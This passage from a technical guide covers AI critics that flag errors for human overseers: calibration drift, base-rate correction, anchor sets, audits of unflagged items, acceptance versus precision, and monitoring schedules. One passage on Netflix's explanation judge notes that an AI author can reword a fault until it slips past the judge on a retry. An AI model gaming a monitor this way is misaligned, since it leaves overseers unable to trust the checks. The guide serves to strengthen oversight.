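leaving aside any sound work the person wrongly rejects. For a check that takes 10 minutes, the thresholds are:

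| Overseer | Bug that costs 1 hour | Bug that costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of the bugs | 24% | 2.4% |
| Catches 35% of the bugs | 48% | 4.8% |

A less skilled overseer should therefore receive fewer programs, or better help with them. The overseer's catch rate has to be measured on the programs where the critic is uncertain, because an overseer who is good on average may be no better than the critic on those.

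For people new to the work, showing evidence without a verdict is the best-supported option on doubtful cases. Experienced overseers may do as well or better without help, so an organisation should test any display on them before adopting it. If they will see the critic's flags, Kunar's results support asking for their own verdict before showing the flags.

When misses are the main danger, overseers should always see the flags after that first verdict, because people often don't open optional ones. The critic should also avoid announcing that it found nothing. When false alarms do more harm, the system could show flags only on request, but raising the critic's threshold is more predictable. A higher threshold removes the least certain flags, while an overseer who has to ask may never see the most certain ones.

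## Keeping a critic calibrated once it is in use

A critic's calibration map is the formula that turns its raw scores into probabilities. Developers fit this map to flags that one version of the critic raised on one stream of work. Both the critic and the work can change once the critic is in use, but the overseer still sees the same percentage for a given score.

### Why a critic drifts

The work a critic reviews can change even if the critic doesn't. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed AI judge gradually stops agreeing with people because the cases it judges have changed. This could happen to a critic when a company adopts a better code-writing model or starts sending the critic a new kind of file.

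The critic can also change, sometimes without notice. *CodeReviewBench* tracks daily how often programmers act on AI review tools' comments. It found eight abrupt shifts across six tools, and five of the shifts matched updates the vendors had announced. Changing a setting, such as lowering effort to save money, can also change how well the critic catches errors. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high effort than at low effort.

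Authors also adapt to the critic, especially when they are AI systems that receive its objections. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Netflix. One model writes a short explanation of why a viewer might like a title. An AI judge rejects bad explanations and gives a reason, and the writer gets up to three more attempts. If the writer only rewords a fault, and the judge catches it 80% of the time, independently on each draft, the fault would get through within four drafts in 59% of cases. Real retries probably do better, because the reason tells the writer what to fix. But work that passed only on a retry still deserves its own audit, and Netflix samples it separately.

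### Correcting for a new base rate

The simplest kind of drift is a change in how common errors are. If the base rate moves from *b*₁ to *b*₂ and nothing else changes, the odds correction for test sets rich in errors works here too:

new odds = old odds × (*b*₂/(1 − *b*₂)) / (*b*₁/(1 − *b*₁)).

Suppose a critic's 60% confidence that an item contains an error was right when 5% of items had errors. That is odds of 1.5 to 1. If only 1% of items now have errors, the correct odds are 1.5 multiplied by 19/99, or about 0.29 to 1, which is a probability of about 22%.

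| Confidence when 5% of items had errors | Correct confidence when 1% do |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 30% | 8% |

With the earlier break-even threshold of 23% for ordinary bugs, an item that the old map puts at 60% is no longer worth flagging.

The formula assumes that the critic's evidence is as strong as before, meaning that it catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of sound answers. This assumption often fails when the author improves, because a better author probably stops making the obvious errors first. Take the earlier critic, which caught 40 of 50 errors in 1,000 answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. Suppose 40 of the errors were obvious and it caught 38 of them, but only 2 of the 10 subtle ones. If a new author makes only the 10 subtle errors, the critic will catch about 2 of them, while the formula assumes it will catch 8.

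| | Predicted by the formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Precision | 7% | 2% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The developer also cannot safely infer the new base rate from how often the critic raises flags. This critic now flags 10.1% of answers. A developer who assumed its sensitivity was still 80% would estimate a base rate of 0.14%, a seventh of the true one. The developer can learn how common errors are, and what kind they are, only by checking a random sample of the work.

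### Telling a changed critic from changed work

When a critic suddenly raises fewer flags, either the work has improved or the critic has become more lenient. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already judged, to tell these explanations apart. The current version of the AI judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes in incoming work can't affect the anchors, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed.

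Li tested the method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt instead, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

Running an ordinary statistical test on the anchors after every new score creates repeated chances for a false alarm. In Li's experiment, this raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead works like a series of fair bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and if nothing has changed, its expected value never grows. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often someone checks.

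Anchors can't show whether a critic handles new kinds of work well. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh set of changed cases. Averages can also hide a local problem. When Li made quality fall slightly in a single topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did.

### Auditing silence

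If people closely check 300 random unflagged items and find no errors, the error rate among unflagged items is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the earlier 3/*n* rule of thumb. The rule works because, if 1% of the items did contain errors, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Establishing a lower limit takes more checks, and each error found increases the number of checks needed for a given limit.

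| To show that the error rate is below | Checks if none has an error | If one does | If two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

The checks have to be thorough. If the auditors notice 70% of errors, 300 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

A limit of 1% is also weaker evidence that a critic catches most errors when errors are rare. Suppose an organisation wants evidence that its critic catches at least 80% of errors. If 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the critic may miss 10 among 865 unflagged answers, or 1.2%, and checking about 260 of these without finding an error would be enough. If only 10 are faulty, the critic may miss just 2 among 893, and the organisation would need about 1,340 checks without an error. A critic that only just meets the target would rarely pass either audit, because the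 sample would usually contain an error. The organisation can combine results from several weeks only if neither the critic nor the work has changed.

An audit of unflagged items, such as 300 out of 10,000, takes less effort if it checks more of the items that scored just below the threshold, because errors are more common there.

| Critic's score | Items | Errors among them | Checked | Each checked item stands for |
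|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Far below it | 9,000 | 18 | 200 | 45 |

On average, the auditors would find 5 errors in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Multiplying these by 10 and 45 respectively and adding the results gives 68, the true total. As in the earlier example with 86 unflagged answers, these weights keep the estimate unbiased. The estimate is also as precise as one from about 525 items chosen purely at random.

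It is easy to concentrate too many checks near the threshold. With 290 checks there and 10 elsewhere, the standard error would be nearly three times that of a simple random sample. Low-scoring items also include the errors that the critic fails to detect at all, so an audit that skipped these items would miss those errors too.

The same technique helps with rare categories. *Between the Commits* (2026) audited statements that two AI coding tools had made during a project. Random sampling would have drawn mostly simple factual claims, so the study sampled each category separately. Factual claims were about 94% accurate for both tools, while Claude's diagnoses of what had caused a problem were 89% accurate.

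### Why acceptance is a poor stand-in for precision

Audits take expert time. The share of flags that people act on takes almost no effort to collect, but it can be far below the critic's precision. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) reports both measures for a code reviewer at ByteDance. Staff labelled samples of its comments by hand every day, and the company tracked how often programmers later changed the flagged lines. Over 18 weeks, precision rose from about 25% to 75%. In Go, one of the company's main programming languages, the share of comments followed by a change stayed near 15% for ten weeks and then reached 26.7%. Even human reviewers' comments led to a change only 35% to 46% of the time.

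One reason for the gap is that a correct comment can be pointless. The reviewer objected to a hard-coded number 100, which did break a common coding rule, but the programmer disliked the comment.

People also leave suggestions unused for reasons other than inaccuracy. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggested code changes, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, only 28.7% were incorrect. In 24.0% of cases the programmer fixed the problem another way, and in 11.2% the programmer said it was fixed but the study found no matching change. This breakdown may not hold for the many suggestions that received no reply.

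The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as acceptance. Cynthia and colleagues found that people had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comment threads as resolved, far above the adoption rate for suggested code. Yet the programmer had accepted the comment in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions they examined.

Closing a review thread or changing a line of code doesn't show that the problem is gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. Reformatting moves the line, so the review comment looks outdated, but the fault remains. A later repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In a test on artificial revision histories, treating a comment as settled once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault remained. The histories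 came from small programs built for the test, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

People also accept wrong suggestions, and do so more readily when checking is difficult. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 385 developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If a critic is moved to harder code, its acceptance rate could therefore rise while its precision falls.

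Acceptance also varies between teams. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) ran in two production lines for a week. One accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code, while acceptance in the other stayed low. Another problem with thumbs-up ratings is that few people give them. In *HalluJudge* (2026), only 557 of 2,000 AI review comments at the software company Atlassian had a rating.

Acceptance is still a reasonable way to compare tools roughly or to notice a sudden change. For *CodeReviewBench*, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how programmers had responded, and considered 60.7% to be about real issues. Across 11 tools, those with a larger share of correct comments tended to have a larger share acted on (rank correlation 0.69). But a developer can't use acceptance to check whether flags labelled 60% are right 60% of the time.

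### Whether people stop paying attention

ByteDance's developers found that programmers who received many comments tended to ignore all of them, and that early inaccurate comments badly damaged trust. *ConceptRM* (2026) calls this a "crying wolf" effect. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how much less often people act on a correct flag after a run of false ones.

Field data on reviewers' attention are mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the change. Reviewers may have become complacent, or the AI's code may have improved.

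By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' accepted code changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. Both results could be true if people now review more changes but less carefully.

Other things besides false alarms wear people out. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 53% of developers agreed that they had less patience and focus for code review than before AI-assisted authoring, and 19% disagreed. Many also reported larger changes and pressure to review faster.

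An organisation can measure how much attention people pay to the critic by planting errors, with someone ready to remove them before the work goes out, and counting how many of the critic's correct flags on them people act on. If a critic catches 80% of errors and people act on 90% of its correct flags, 72% of errors get fixed through the critic. If people act on only 60%, that falls to 48%, even though the critic's sensitivity and precision haven't changed. To find out whether false alarms are the cause, the organisation could randomly give some teams a stricter threshold for raising flags and compare how teams respond to the planted errors.

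### A monitoring schedule

For every item, flagged or not, the log should record the critic's raw score, the probability shown, the type of work, the overseer's verdict and how long the check took. It should also record the critic's exact version, prompt, settings and access to other files. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds the provider and the numerical precision of the computation, because rounding differences can change a model's output.

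| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Check a random sample of flags and a weighted sample of unflagged items. Rescore some anchors. Look for sudden changes in acceptance. |
| Before any change to the critic's model, prompt, settings or tools | Run the old and new versions on the anchors and on recent work. Re-measure sensitivity, false alarms and calibration for each main type of error. |
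| When the authors or the type of work change | Estimate the base rate again from a random sample, and compare the errors with the earlier ones. |
| Every three months | Repeat the full test with new natural and planted errors, and measure how often people act on correct flags. |

People can compare two versions of a critic on recent work without checking all of it. *RADE* suggests recording how often the old and new versions decide differently. If they differ on 30 of 400 programs, people can learn which version makes fewer wrong decisions by checking only those 30, because on the rest both versions are right or both are wrong. They would still need a broader sample to measure either version's sensitivity or to spot changes in the content of the flags.

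Netflix's weekly check is a useful model. At least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and their majority verdict counts as correct. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. For example, if three raters score 94%, 90% and 86%, the limit is 82%. The limit drops when a sample is hard enough to divide the raters, so difficult cases alone shouldn't set off an alert. But a standard deviation from three people is very imprecise, and each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the raters' scores. Kong and colleagues report no alerts during a five-week trial, so the retuning that should follow an alert hasn't been tested in live use.

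What to do about a problem depends on which measurements have moved.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Errors have become rarer or more common, but are of the same kinds and as easy for the critic to spot | Apply the base-rate correction |
| The critic still ranks errors well, but its stated confidence no longer matches the share that are right | Fit a new calibration map |
| Confidence is accurate, but the cost of a missed error or the time to check a flag has changed | Set a new threshold |
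| People ignore correct flags | Try a higher threshold or fewer minor flags |
| Ranking has worsened right after an update | Return to the old version |
| Ranking has worsened because the work contains new kinds of errors | Give the critic the information it lacks, or retrain it on them |

A new calibration map requires judged flags from the current critic on current work, and a separate set to test it. Old flags can mislead because the same raw score may now mean something different. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also recommends checking how many new scores fall outside the range of the calibration data. If all the judged flags scored between 0.4 and 0.9, there is no evidence for calibrating a flag at 0.97, so the overseer should see that flag without a percentage until people have judged enough flags with similar scores.
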